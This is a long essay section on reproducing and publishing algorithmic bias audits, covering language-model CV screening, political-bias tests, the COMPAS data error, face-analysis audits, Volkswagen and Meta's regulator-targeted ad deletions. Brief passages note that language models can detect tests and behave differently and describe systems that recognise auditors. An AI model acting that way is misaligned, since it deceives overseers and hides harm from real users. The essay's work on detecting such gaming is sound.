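The elite-university effect in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, more than GPT-4.1's changed in a year. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose from 0.27 in the first half of a single run to 0.42 in the second, although that may have been chance. Two careful auditors could therefore publish different numbers for the same model within weeks of each other. An auditor who runs the test twice and reports both results gives readers some idea of how much repeat results might differ.

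The general claim held up much better than the numbers. In all 16 runs of the original pitch, across every model and date, founders from elite universities received more money. In October the same was true in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, though in a few the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Readers could therefore use the 2025 audit to learn whether language models favour such founders, but not how much a particular model favours them.

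### What a rerun needs on record

When a rerun gives a different result, readers need to know whether the system or the test changed. Facchini recommends most of the records below.

| Record | Why someone repeating the audit needs it |
|---|---|
| Model name requested, as a dated version | Providers redirect general names to newer models |
| Model name returned with each answer | A different model may have answered |
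| Server configuration code, if the provider returns one | The provider may run the same model differently |
| Date and time of each call | Readers can compare it with the changes a provider announces |
| Settings, such as randomness, reasoning effort and system prompt | Any of them can alter the answers |
| Exact prompts, with a hash of the file | Readers can confirm that the wording is the same |
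| Rules for the outcome, such as currency and rounding | Two auditors might otherwise measure different things |
| Raw answers | Readers can recompute the result after the model has gone |

DeepSeek's models show why the outcome rules matter. The 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded about 30,400 euros more. In its 2026 successor, the difference in amounts fell to about 9,400 euros, but the gap in how often founders were funded grew to 33 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would have reported that the bias had shrunk by two thirds.

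These records can reveal a change in a model but can't rule one out. Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same model name in September and October, but its results changed. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google disclosed the substitution in a changelog, but according to Facchini, the model's response doesn't indicate it.

OpenAI plans to shut down the dated version of GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, and after that nobody outside the company will be able to repeat Facchini's comparison. Readers will still have the raw answers, which Facchini has put online. An auditor can avoid this problem by testing a model that anyone can download and keeping a copy, but this isn't possible with a commercial model available only through its provider.

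### The error in ProPublica's COMPAS data

Raw records can also let someone correct an audit years later. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) at the news organisation ProPublica, examined software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. It compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their behaviour over the next two years. The defendants were real, so this was not a persona audit, but it shows what others can do with an auditor's files. ProPublica's data and analysis notebook were already on GitHub the day after publication, when a blog post, *ProPublica report recidivism risk models are racist* (2016), discussed the findings.

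ProPublica found that the COMPAS software had rated 45 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of the white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, used ProPublica's data to argue that the scores were unbiased, because 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants with those higher ratings had reoffended. Three other specialists also published a rebuttal based on the data. The dispute led to mathematical work showing that a score generally can't meet both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's when the groups reoffend at different rates.

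Neither rebuttal noticed that the data contained a mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by drawing a graph of the dates on which defendants had received their scores. ProPublica had collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two full years only if they had been scored by 1 April 2014. It correctly removed those scored later who hadn't reoffended, but kept 998 who had. The counts in Barenstein's paper give these figures:

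| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Reoffended within two years | 3,251 (45.1%) | 2,253 (36.2%) |
| Of those rated medium or high risk, share who reoffended | 2,035 of 3,317 (61%) | 1,412 of 2,694 (52%) |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated medium or high risk | 1,282 of 3,963 (32%) | 1,282 of 3,963 (32%) |

The last row is the measure ProPublica had relied on. It and its racial gap are the same in the corrected file, because the measure counts only people who did not reoffend, and all the wrongly included people had reoffended. Northpointe's measure fell from 63 to 55 percent for Black defendants and from 59 to 49 percent for white defendants. Barenstein also noticed that ProPublica had, for no clear reason, left out the last 756 people in its full list.

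Publication made this correction possible, but the correction took three years. By then the data had become perhaps the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness. Researchers mostly used it to test their own methods and had little reason to inspect the dates. Another team had rebuilt the dataset from ProPublica's database in 2018 and may have avoided the mistake without pointing it out.

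The correction also depended on ProPublica having released a row for each defendant, with dates. Nobody could have found the 998 people from summary tables. For a CV audit, the equivalent would be a file listing every CV with the program's answer and the time of the request.

### Two companies test for political bias

In autumn 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in chatbots, but they released very different amounts of their tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five phrasings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests, one for each side of an issue, and checks whether the chatbot helps equally with both.

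| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts released | Ten examples | All 1,350 pairs |
| Instructions for the model that grades the answers | A simplified outline | In full |
| Models tested | Four, all its own | Six, from five companies |
| Main result | GPT-5 models about 30% less biased than earlier ones | 94% and 95% for two Claude models; 66% to 97% for the others |

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have rerun its test, and nobody could do so exactly without the other 490 or so questions. Researchers have borrowed its ideas instead. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) drew on the report to define its own four kinds of bias. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. Outsiders couldn't check that figure even with every question, because it comes from private conversations.

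Anthropic's release lets readers question its comparison of Claude with other models. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's system prompt, which included instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect results. Anyone who thinks the prompt favoured Claude can run the test without it.

The release also shows how far the scores depend on the grader, which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the document that accompanies the data, reports that GPT-5 gave the same verdict 92 percent of the time. That sounds high, but most pairs were even-handed, so the two graders would often have agreed by chance. The document also gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

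$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With $\kappa = 0.55$ and $p_o = 0.92$, $p_e$ is about 0.82. The graders' agreement was thus a little over halfway from chance to perfect, which is respectable, but a different grader could still change a close ranking.

Outsiders have used the test, though not to check the original scores. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) ran the 1,350 pairs on a small Llama model to see whether a new training method made it more even-handed. The model's score before that training, 82 percent, isn't comparable with the 66 percent Anthropic reported for the much larger Llama 4 Maverick, because the study used a different grader and told the model to be unbiased. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's grading rules in a study of how political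 neutrality varies with the language of the prompt. No one seems to have published a rerun of Anthropic's six-model comparison, more than a year after the company invited others to reproduce it.

Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers that acknowledged opposing views from 28 to 35 percent. It noted the change at the foot of the page but didn't say how the mistake was found.

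### When a second audit disagrees

People can often retest a claim without the original files. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray (2026) had 7,434 people judge chatbots' answers, and counted an answer as neutral if people on both sides approved of it about equally. By that standard, the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, but Grok's did not. A Washington Post investigation found nearly the opposite for Gemini and Grok. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Grok leaned left more often than not, while Gemini gave both sides in 93 percent of cases. Anthropic's test had put Gemini and Grok almost level, at 97 and 96 percent.

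The three tests define neutrality differently and may have covered different versions of the models, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. To find out which difference matters, someone would need each test's questions, answers and model versions. They could then score one test's answers by another test's rules.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether a published finding about charitable aid held in hiring, lending and medical triage. In the original study, models favoured minority applicants when rating applicants one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Over 40,726 requests to five models, the advantage in ratings appeared again at about half its published size. For ranking, the team could rule out a penalty as large as the original only in hiring. It also found that models favoured whichever candidate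 was listed first, by as much as any demographic effect it measured. If two ranking audits disagree and neither has published the order of its candidates, readers can't tell whether the results differ because of race or because of the order.

Disclosing an audit's personas and protocol is necessary for explaining why two audits disagree and for checking an analysis after the system is no longer available. It isn't enough for repeating the test, which also requires access to the same system and someone willing to spend months on a result already credited to another person.

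## Whether companies fit their systems to tests they know

When an auditor publishes personas so that others can repeat the audit, the audited company can see them too. If the company does better on the next audit, it may have made its system fairer to real people. It may instead have fitted the system to the test, on purpose or by accident, without changing much else. Or it may be deceiving the auditor with a system that detects the test and behaves differently during it.

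Suppose a CV-screening program has a gap of 8 percentage points and the auditor publishes the CVs. (The numbers are invented.)

| What the company does | Later gap on the published CVs | Gap on new CVs from the same auditor | Gap among real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fits the program to the published CVs | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Recognises the auditor and answers differently | 0 | 0 | 8 |

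Fitting is a matter of degree, so a real company might fall anywhere between the top two rows. Rerunning the published CVs can't distinguish between any of these companies. New CVs expose narrow fitting, but detecting deception requires evidence from ordinary use. Most of what we know about how companies respond comes from tests that didn't use personas.

### Face analysis after Gender Shades

The best-known evidence of companies repairing their systems concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. They used photographs of members of parliament, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. In May 2017 all three products did worst on darker-skinned women. The researchers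 sent the companies the paper without the company names in December 2017, and published it with the names in February 2018.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the same test on 21 August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not covered. The gap in the table is each product's highest error rate minus its lowest across four groups: darker women, darker men, lighter women and lighter men.

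| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

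The audit probably caused much of this improvement. All three named companies released new versions within about six months of receiving the paper, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced theirs. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, although that group also had the highest error rates to begin with.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos adds less than it seems to, because nobody had tested them in 2017 and they might have improved just as quickly from a worse start. Kairos did know about the problem, since its chief executive had written a public response to *Gender Shades*, but its product still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women.

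The researchers had not given the photographs to any company or to the public before the second test, so the named companies improved on test items they had never received. That improvement is much more likely to have come from repair than from memorisation. This is good evidence for publishing the method and the results, but it shows little about what happens when auditors publish the items too. However, the paper contained enough information for someone to rebuild the collection of photographs, and Raji and Buolamwini accept that the companies may have fitted their products to it.

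IBM did test its product on a replica. It reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 percent. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99 percent confident. Amazon also argued for a 99 percent threshold after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that its face recognition had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police photographs. According to Vecchione and colleagues, Amazon objected to the ACLU's use of an 80 percent threshold, and the ACLU replied that 80 was the default. A company can greatly improve its score without changing its system by choosing settings that few customers use. An audit protocol should therefore specify the settings that customers actually get.

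### Improvement on the tested task

A company might fix only what an auditor measured. Raji, Gebru and colleagues looked for this in *Saving Face* (2020) by testing several tasks. They collected photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin, with ten smiling and ten unsmiling pictures of each person. In October 2019 they tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on these photographs. Earlier audits had publicly named Microsoft and Amazon for errors in classifying gender, but none had covered Clarifai. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst of the four groups.

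| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing gender (the task in the earlier audits) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Guessing age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors have tested. The gender and age rows fit that explanation very well, but there are other possible explanations. Age is much harder to guess than gender. Microsoft and Amazon were both right on gender more than 99 percent of the time, but even with a margin of eight years, Microsoft was right on age 74 percent of the time and Amazon 58 percent, which left much more room for a gap between groups. The groups' average ages also differed, from 32 for lighter-skinned women to 41 for darker-skinned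 men, and some ages may be easier to guess than others. The study also has no age results from before the audits. Microsoft's age gap could have been 40 points in 2017, which would mean that its repair did spread to age.

Clarifai had never faced a public audit, yet its gaps on age and smiling were smaller than those of the two companies that had. The gaps may have been smaller only because Clarifai was bad at both tasks for everyone. It was right about smiles 56 percent of the time.

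The gender row gives more support to publication. Amazon's gap was 31.4 points on the parliamentarians in 2018 and half a point on the celebrities a year later. The two sets of photographs may differ in difficulty, but a product that had merely memorised the parliamentarians would not do well on the celebrities. However, all three products could name most of the celebrities, so the companies already had pictures of them. Familiarity alone can't explain Amazon's small gap, though, because Clarifai named 95 percent of the celebrities correctly and still had a gender gap of 19 points.

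The evidence suggests that the companies made real repairs within the tested task, but gives some reason to doubt that the repairs extended beyond it. In a persona audit, the equivalent would be a program that no longer reacts to names but is still biased over clubs and colleges, as in the earlier example.

Some companies respond to a public test by making their systems harder to test again. According to Raji and colleagues, IBM removed face recognition from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos put its product behind an expensive paywall after *Actionable Auditing* named the company. This stopped some developers from using flawed products, but other business customers might still have been using them where auditors couldn't examine them.

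### High scores on public tests of language models

Developers of language models can download most of the tests that researchers use to measure bias. One of the best known is BBQ, a set of questions from 2022. Each question comes with a short story about two people from different social groups, such as a grandfather and his grandson, and asks which one did something that fits a stereotype. In the ambiguous versions, the story gives no clue, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. In the other versions, an extra sentence gives the answer. Anthropic's safety reports from 2025 give its Claude models near-perfect scores on the ambiguous questions and somewhat lower scores on the others.

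That pattern could come from a model that treats everyone fairly and is slightly too cautious, or from one that has learned to answer "can't tell" whenever a question looks like BBQ. The questions have been online for years, so a model may have trained on them, which researchers call contamination. A fair model would also do well on BBQ, so a near-perfect score doesn't prove contamination. It does show saturation, which means that the test has become too easy to distinguish between good systems.

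In 2023, Anthropic published another such test, a set of short, invented decisions, such as whether to hire someone or give them credit, with the person's race and gender varied. The company found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias. Other researchers reported the same for real CVs with the names changed. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, checked whether such instructions would still work if the test looked more like real hiring.

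The researchers asked models to decide whether to interview a candidate, and used four instructions against bias, from a brief legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In the simple version, the prompt contained little besides the CV. The realistic versions added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The instructions against bias were the same in all versions.

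| What the prompt contained | Gap in interview rates by race |
|---|---|
| CV only, yes-or-no answer | Close to zero; under 2 points for all four downloadable models |
| Meta's details, yes-or-no answer | 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash; up to 11 for the downloadable models |
| Meta's details, reasons before the answer | None detectable in the three commercial models |
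| Meta's details, reasons before the answer, top 10 percent only | The gap returned |

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Gao and colleagues also found gaps favouring Black candidates in some newer models, but these were much smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description had caused the gaps they found, but removing it made little difference. They also examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and the model's stated reasoning never mentioned either.

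Anyone who relied on the simple test would have badly misjudged these models. The developers may have trained them to pass it.

### Why a gap between simple and realistic tests doesn't prove gaming

Karvonen and Marks added the instructions against bias to both versions themselves. The experiment shows that such instructions are fragile. It doesn't show that any developer prepared its model for the simple test, and they don't claim it does.

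A realistic test can also reveal more bias just because more of its candidates are borderline. Suppose a model gives each CV a score, adds a bonus of $b$ for one group, and selects everyone who reaches a cut-off $c$. The name then changes the decision only for people who fall short of the cut-off by no more than the bonus:

$$\text{gap} = \text{share of CVs with scores from } c-b \text{ up to, but not including, } c$$

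Suppose the bonus is 2 points (these numbers are also invented). In the simple test, the cut-off is 60 and only one CV in 100 scores 58 or 59, so the gap is 1 percentage point. In a stricter test, the cut-off is 80 and nine CVs in 100 score 78 or 79, so the gap is 9 percentage points, even though the model's bias is the same. A cut-off can also be so strict that the bias no longer shows. Karvonen and Marks had to use an older Claude model in the condition with the 10 percent rule because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

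To find out whether a model has been fitted to a public test, a researcher needs something Karvonen and Marks did not set out to provide, which is a new test that is just as simple as the published one. The total difference then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{G_{\text{realistic}} - G_{\text{published simple}}}_{\text{total difference}} = \underbrace{(G_{\text{new simple}} - G_{\text{published simple}})}_{\text{fitting or contamination}} + \underbrace{(G_{\text{realistic}} - G_{\text{new simple}})}_{\text{realism}}$$

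Here $G$ is the gap on each test. If a model has a gap of 1 point on the published simple test, 2 on a new simple test and 9 on a realistic one, realism explains 7 of the 8 points between the published and realistic tests. If the gap on the new simple test is 8 instead, fitting explains 7 of them. The new test has to match the published one closely in length, style and difficulty, or the first bracket will also measure those differences. Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so even a new test may understate the gap in ordinary use.

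Karvonen and Marks also give an example of a published test that helped with a repair. They took Anthropic's public dataset and recorded the internal activity of four downloadable models as they read about people of different races and genders. The average difference between two groups gives a direction $u$ in the model's internal space, scaled to length 1. They then altered the model's activity $v$ at every layer while it judged real CVs:

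$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - m)\,u$$

The product $v \cdot u$ measures how far the activity lies along that direction, and $m$ is the midpoint between the two groups. After the change, every candidate has the midpoint value along that direction, so the model can no longer use it to tell the groups apart. The gaps in the realistic tests fell below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1.

The repair worked on CVs and company descriptions that were not in the public dataset. It also reduced a bias triggered by colleges with mostly Black students, though the data used to find the direction didn't include colleges as a cue. The models lost 0.1 to 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. A company that withheld its product from auditors could still apply the method, which requires only the published data and access to the company's own model.

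### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen is the clearest case of a company that built a product to recognise a test. American regulators measured exhaust fumes in a laboratory, where a car ran on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and then switched on the full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. The company admitted the deception in 2015, after selling about 11 million cars with the software worldwide.

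Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. This second measurement worked without a secret laboratory test because the software treated the conditions as normal driving. The US Environmental Protection Agency later told carmakers that it would add tests it wouldn't describe in advance. The standard test stayed public, so honest manufacturers could design cars to meet it.

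This case shows that a large company will sometimes design its product to detect a known test, even when many employees have to keep quiet about it and the penalties are severe. Detection may be easier in a bias audit, because the company may have every request in its logs, but the motive is often weaker. Volkswagen couldn't sell a car that failed, and running the full emissions controls made its cars worse in ways that customers would notice. A hiring company that ignores names when it scores CVs gives up very little, so it may find fixing the system easier than deceiving auditors. Where fairness would reduce revenue, for instance because a social network's most profitable adverts reach men and women unequally, a company is more likely to behave as Volkswagen did.

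Vecchione and colleagues note that researchers in older field experiments on discrimination often sent the two versions of an application to different employers, which helped them avoid suspicion. An auditor of a single hiring program can't do that, but can give the two groups different CVs instead of matched pairs. This makes the test less precise. In the earlier example of a program that selects 44 percent of white-named candidates and 36 percent of Black-named ones, an unpaired test needs about two and a half times as many CVs per group to measure the gap equally well.

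### Meta and the regulators' searches

The Meta case is closer to AI audits, and harder to classify. Carrier Management (2025) reprinted a Reuters investigation, based on internal documents, into Meta's handling of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Anyone can search current adverts by keyword in Meta's public Ad Library, and Japanese regulators were using it as a simple check on how well the company controlled scams. Meta wanted to avoid a rule that would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that this would cost about 2 billion dollars worldwide, plus up to 4.8 percent of its revenue.

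Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names Japanese users of the library searched for most. They ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent. In the documents, they described the aim as making such material "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Within a few months, they had gone four days without finding a scam advert. A prominent legislator said that fraudulent adverts were decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the rule. Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries, described in one document as meant to "mimic what regulators may search for".

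Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about this, because the company had removed the adverts from its platforms as well as from the library. He said that fewer scam adverts in the library meant fewer on the platforms. The removals make this different from Volkswagen's software, because a deleted scam could no longer cheat anybody. But a fall in the scams regulators find doesn't show a similar fall across the platforms if staff look mainly where regulators look. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are 10,000 scam adverts, of which 500 turn up in the regulators' searches. If Meta deletes those 500, the regulators see a fall of 100 percent, while the platform has lost 5 percent of its scams. The documents, as Reuters reported them, don't show how large this difference was in Japan.

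I would therefore call the deletions narrow fitting with an intention to mislead. Meta inferred the keywords from searches on its own website, not from a list supplied by regulators, so the deletions don't support a simple case for secrecy. Meta also set its systems to recheck every advert that appeared in a new search, so a regulator could change the results by searching for scams. An auditor who sends the same personas to a hiring company every year runs a similar risk, whether or not anyone publishes them.

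A company may also fix a real problem only where a regulator checks. When Taiwan made Meta verify advertisers, scam adverts fell there. According to the same documents, Meta's algorithms then showed many of the blocked adverts to people in other countries, and staff acknowledged that this would move the harm there. An audit of Taiwan alone would have recorded only the improvement.

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had broken EU law by failing to protect users from scam adverts, as Smalley reported in *European Commission* (2026). The Commission's investigation indicated that people in the EU had seen such adverts billions of times, which suggests the problem remained large in a market where Meta had used its playbook. But the reported finding is about how Meta assessed and managed the risk, and doesn't settle whether Meta misled anyone about searches.

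Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite criticism of a study of political polarisation on Facebook, after others found that the algorithm had behaved differently during the study than before it. The study resembles a bias audit more than a search for scams does, but platforms change their algorithms for many reasons, and the timing alone can't show that Meta meant to influence the result.

### What would settle it for persona audits

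The direct evidence that companies game published persona audits is very weak, since none of these cases involves a company that received an auditor's personas and then fitted its system to them. The evidence that companies make real repairs is stronger, but it comes from face analysis, where the companies didn't have the photographs. The Volkswagen and Meta cases, together with the formal results on what a company could do, show that gaming is possible and that some large companies will do it when enough money is at stake. They don't show how often companies game bias audits. The lack of known cases isn't very reassuring, because a company that fits its program to published CVs leaves no visible trace until someone tests the program with different ones.

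An auditor could measure the effect of publication by letting chance decide what to publish:

1. Write 40 families of paired CVs for the same kinds of job, each with its own names and wording, and publish a fingerprint of the whole file.
2. Choose 20 families at random. Test several companies' programs on these, and publish the CVs, the protocol and the results with the companies' names.
3. Wait until the companies have released new versions.
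4. Test the new versions on all 40 families, through ordinary customer accounts.

Since chance decided which families to publish, the two halves should be about equally difficult. The auditor doesn't have to run the withheld half at the start, so those CVs never enter a company's logs before the final test. The effect of fitting is then

$$\text{fitting} = G_{\text{withheld, after}} - G_{\text{published, after}}$$

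Suppose the gap on the published families falls from 8 points to 2 in a year, while the gap on the withheld families is then 6. Fitting accounts for 4 points of the improvement. The other 2 points extend to CVs the companies never saw. The audit may have prompted that general improvement, or it may have happened anyway. To find out which, the auditor could prepare tests for several traits and publish the tests for only some of those traits, again chosen at random. If the gaps for age and disability also shrink by 2 points even though their tests were not published, publicity about race probably didn't cause the general improvement.

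The auditor would need about 2,000 published pairs and 2,000 withheld ones per program to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-point difference, if the program gives inconsistent results on one pair in five. That is a minimum, because CVs in the same family share names and wording and so aren't fully independent evidence. To check that the draw produced comparable halves, the auditor could also run all 40 families on a downloadable model released before the publication date. Nobody can have fitted that model to the published half, so any difference in its results between the halves must come from the CVs.

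This design would still miss a company that recognises the auditor's accounts. To detect this, the auditor needs to test the program in ordinary use. A few employers who already use the program could mix the withheld CVs into their normal batches of applications, a handful at a time, and send the auditor the decisions. If the gap is larger there than in the auditor's own accounts, the program is treating the auditor's accounts differently from customers' accounts.

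## What publication does to auditors and to the people behind the personas

A platform that recognises an auditor's accounts can treat them differently or close them. Most large platforms forbid fake accounts, so a published account script can be a written admission that the auditor broke the rules. This risk falls mostly on sock-puppet audits. An auditor who sends invented CVs to a language model through a paid account in their own name runs much less risk, although the provider can still close that account.

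### Blocked accounts

TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of their audit and another 15 afterwards. They had planned to use about 42 accounts, so TikTok may have banned nearly half of them. The team couldn't run the audit in Italy because TikTok banned the accounts there too quickly. TikTok may not have known that the accounts belonged to researchers. The team used proxy servers to make each account appear to be in a chosen country, but some of the servers were located elsewhere, and the team suspects that this triggered the bans.

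Blocking an account can distort an audit's results as well as cut the audit short. TikTok flagged the team's German account as suspicious before it could finish its four sessions. The account's feed resembled the American feeds much more than the French, Romanian and Ukrainian feeds did, but the team thinks the smaller number of videos may explain the resemblance.

Hidden restrictions, often called shadow bans, are harder to notice because the account seems to work normally. In an invented example, a social network shows men a certain job advert 8 percentage points more often than women. If it quietly gives a quarter of the test accounts the same generic feed, the auditor measures a gap of 6 points. If it does this to all of them, the auditor measures no gap. There is little direct evidence that platforms do this to auditors. The likes and follows missing from TikTok's records aren't evidence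 of it, because they were missing for ordinary web accounts too.

X locked some of the accounts that Morosini and colleagues ran until the team verified an email address, so those accounts missed browsing sessions. The team checked whether accounts dropped out more often in one condition than another and found no evidence that they did. Every audit should include this check, though it can't detect whether a platform is showing an account a generic feed.

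### What a published script gives away

X says it has over 500 million monthly users. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 accounts on it and publishes their browsing pattern, which fits 900 of them and one ordinary user in 100,000. (These numbers are invented too.) X would find 5,000 ordinary users who match, so the share of matching accounts that belong to the auditor is

$$\frac{900}{900 + 5{,}000} \approx 15\%$$

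If X banned them all, it would lose more than five real users for every test account. Suppose the auditor also names the disposable email service that all its accounts used, and one in 100 of the matching ordinary users has an address there. Only 50 of those users still match, and the share of test accounts rises to 900 out of 950, or 95 percent.

Readers need the browsing rules to understand what the audit measured, but they learn almost nothing about bias from the name of the email service. Morosini and colleagues named their email service and described their computer-generated landscape profile pictures. This did them no harm, since the accounts had finished running long before publication, but a team that copies the method should probably change both.

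### Sandvig v. Barr

American auditors used to worry about prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. If a website's terms define what is authorised, lying on a registration form might be a crime. In 2016 four researchers and a news publisher challenged the law in the case now known as *Sandvig v. Barr*. The first plaintiff, Christian Sandvig, had co-written *Auditing Algorithms*. Two of the others, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, planned to post fictitious job seekers and vacancies on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated.

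In March 2020 Judge John Bates held that breaking a consumer website's terms does not by itself violate the act. The plan was therefore not a crime, so he dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment would have protected the researchers.

Morosini and colleagues, who also consulted a law clinic, describe the ruling in a footnote as a 2018 decision that allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms of service. It gives auditors less protection than that, because it concerns only criminal liability under one federal law and other courts don't have to follow it. It doesn't stop a platform from closing accounts or suing for breach of contract.

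The Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but left open whether breaking a limit set only by a contract or policy can violate it. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone had created fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites. That policy covers most of what a hiring auditor would want to do, but a later administration could withdraw it. For now, an auditor who publishes a protocol that uses fictional accounts has more to fear from a civil lawsuit than from prosecution.

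### X Corp. v. Media Matters

Media Matters for America is a left-leaning non-profit that monitors the media. On 16 November 2023 it published an article with screenshots of adverts for Apple, IBM, Oracle and other companies next to pro-Nazi posts on X. Most of the companies withdrew their adverts, and X sued four days later. The article was not a bias audit, but its screenshots came from a test account, and much of the dispute is about how Media Matters set up the account.

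X had no need of a published protocol. According to X Corp.'s *Complaint* (2023), the company's internal records showed that:

- The account was more than 30 days old, which got it past X's advert filter for new users.
- It followed only 30 accounts, compared with an average of 219, and all of them belonged either to fringe figures or to big advertisers.
- It scrolled and refreshed until it was seeing 13 to 15 times as many adverts per hour as a typical user.

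X alleged that Media Matters told its readers none of this, made the account private so nobody could see whom it followed, and cropped the screenshots to hide the rest of the feed.

These are allegations, and X did not claim that the screenshots were forged. It accepted that the adverts had appeared next to the posts but argued that Media Matters had engineered the pairings. It said that they made up about 0.0000009 percent of the adverts shown that day, or one in 110 million. This figure doesn't measure how often adverts appear beside extremist posts, because it counts only the pairings in the article and divides them by every advert shown to anybody on X. The screenshots don't show how often it happens either, but they are evidence that X's safeguards could fail, and using an unusual account is a reasonable way to test that. Still, readers could easily have taken the headline, which said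 that X "has been placing" adverts next to such content, as a description of ordinary use.

Media Matters' president, Angelo Carusone, said the group "stands behind its reporting" (Reuters, *X's lawsuit against Media Matters to head to trial in April 2025*, 2024). Media Matters has called the report accurate and the lawsuit meritless. In a court filing, Media Matters (2024) said the press had been covering adverts next to hate speech on X for more than a year before the article.

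Supporters of publication can point out that secrecy didn't protect Media Matters from X, which had the logs. It only kept the set-up from readers, and X built much of its case on that omission. Two sentences about the 30 accounts and the refreshing would have weakened the charge that the article misled people, though they would also have made the article less striking. They might not have prevented the lawsuit. FIRE, a free-speech group, regards the suit as an attempt to impose costs on a critic, and a company with that aim could also sue over a fully documented test.

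No court had decided by August 2026 whether the article was false or misleading. Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the case in August 2024, but only because X had made "sufficient allegations" (Law & Crime, *'Sufficient allegations'*), a much lower standard than proof. In September 2025 he again refused to move the case from Texas to California, as Koenig (2025) reported in *Media Matters Again Denied Transfer Of X's Nazi Posts Suit*. The latest appeal ruling, by Graves (2026), in *In re Media Matters for America*, replaced a 2025 opinion and left a separate appeal on hold. It also ordered a new analysis of where the case belongs, nearly three years after the article was published.

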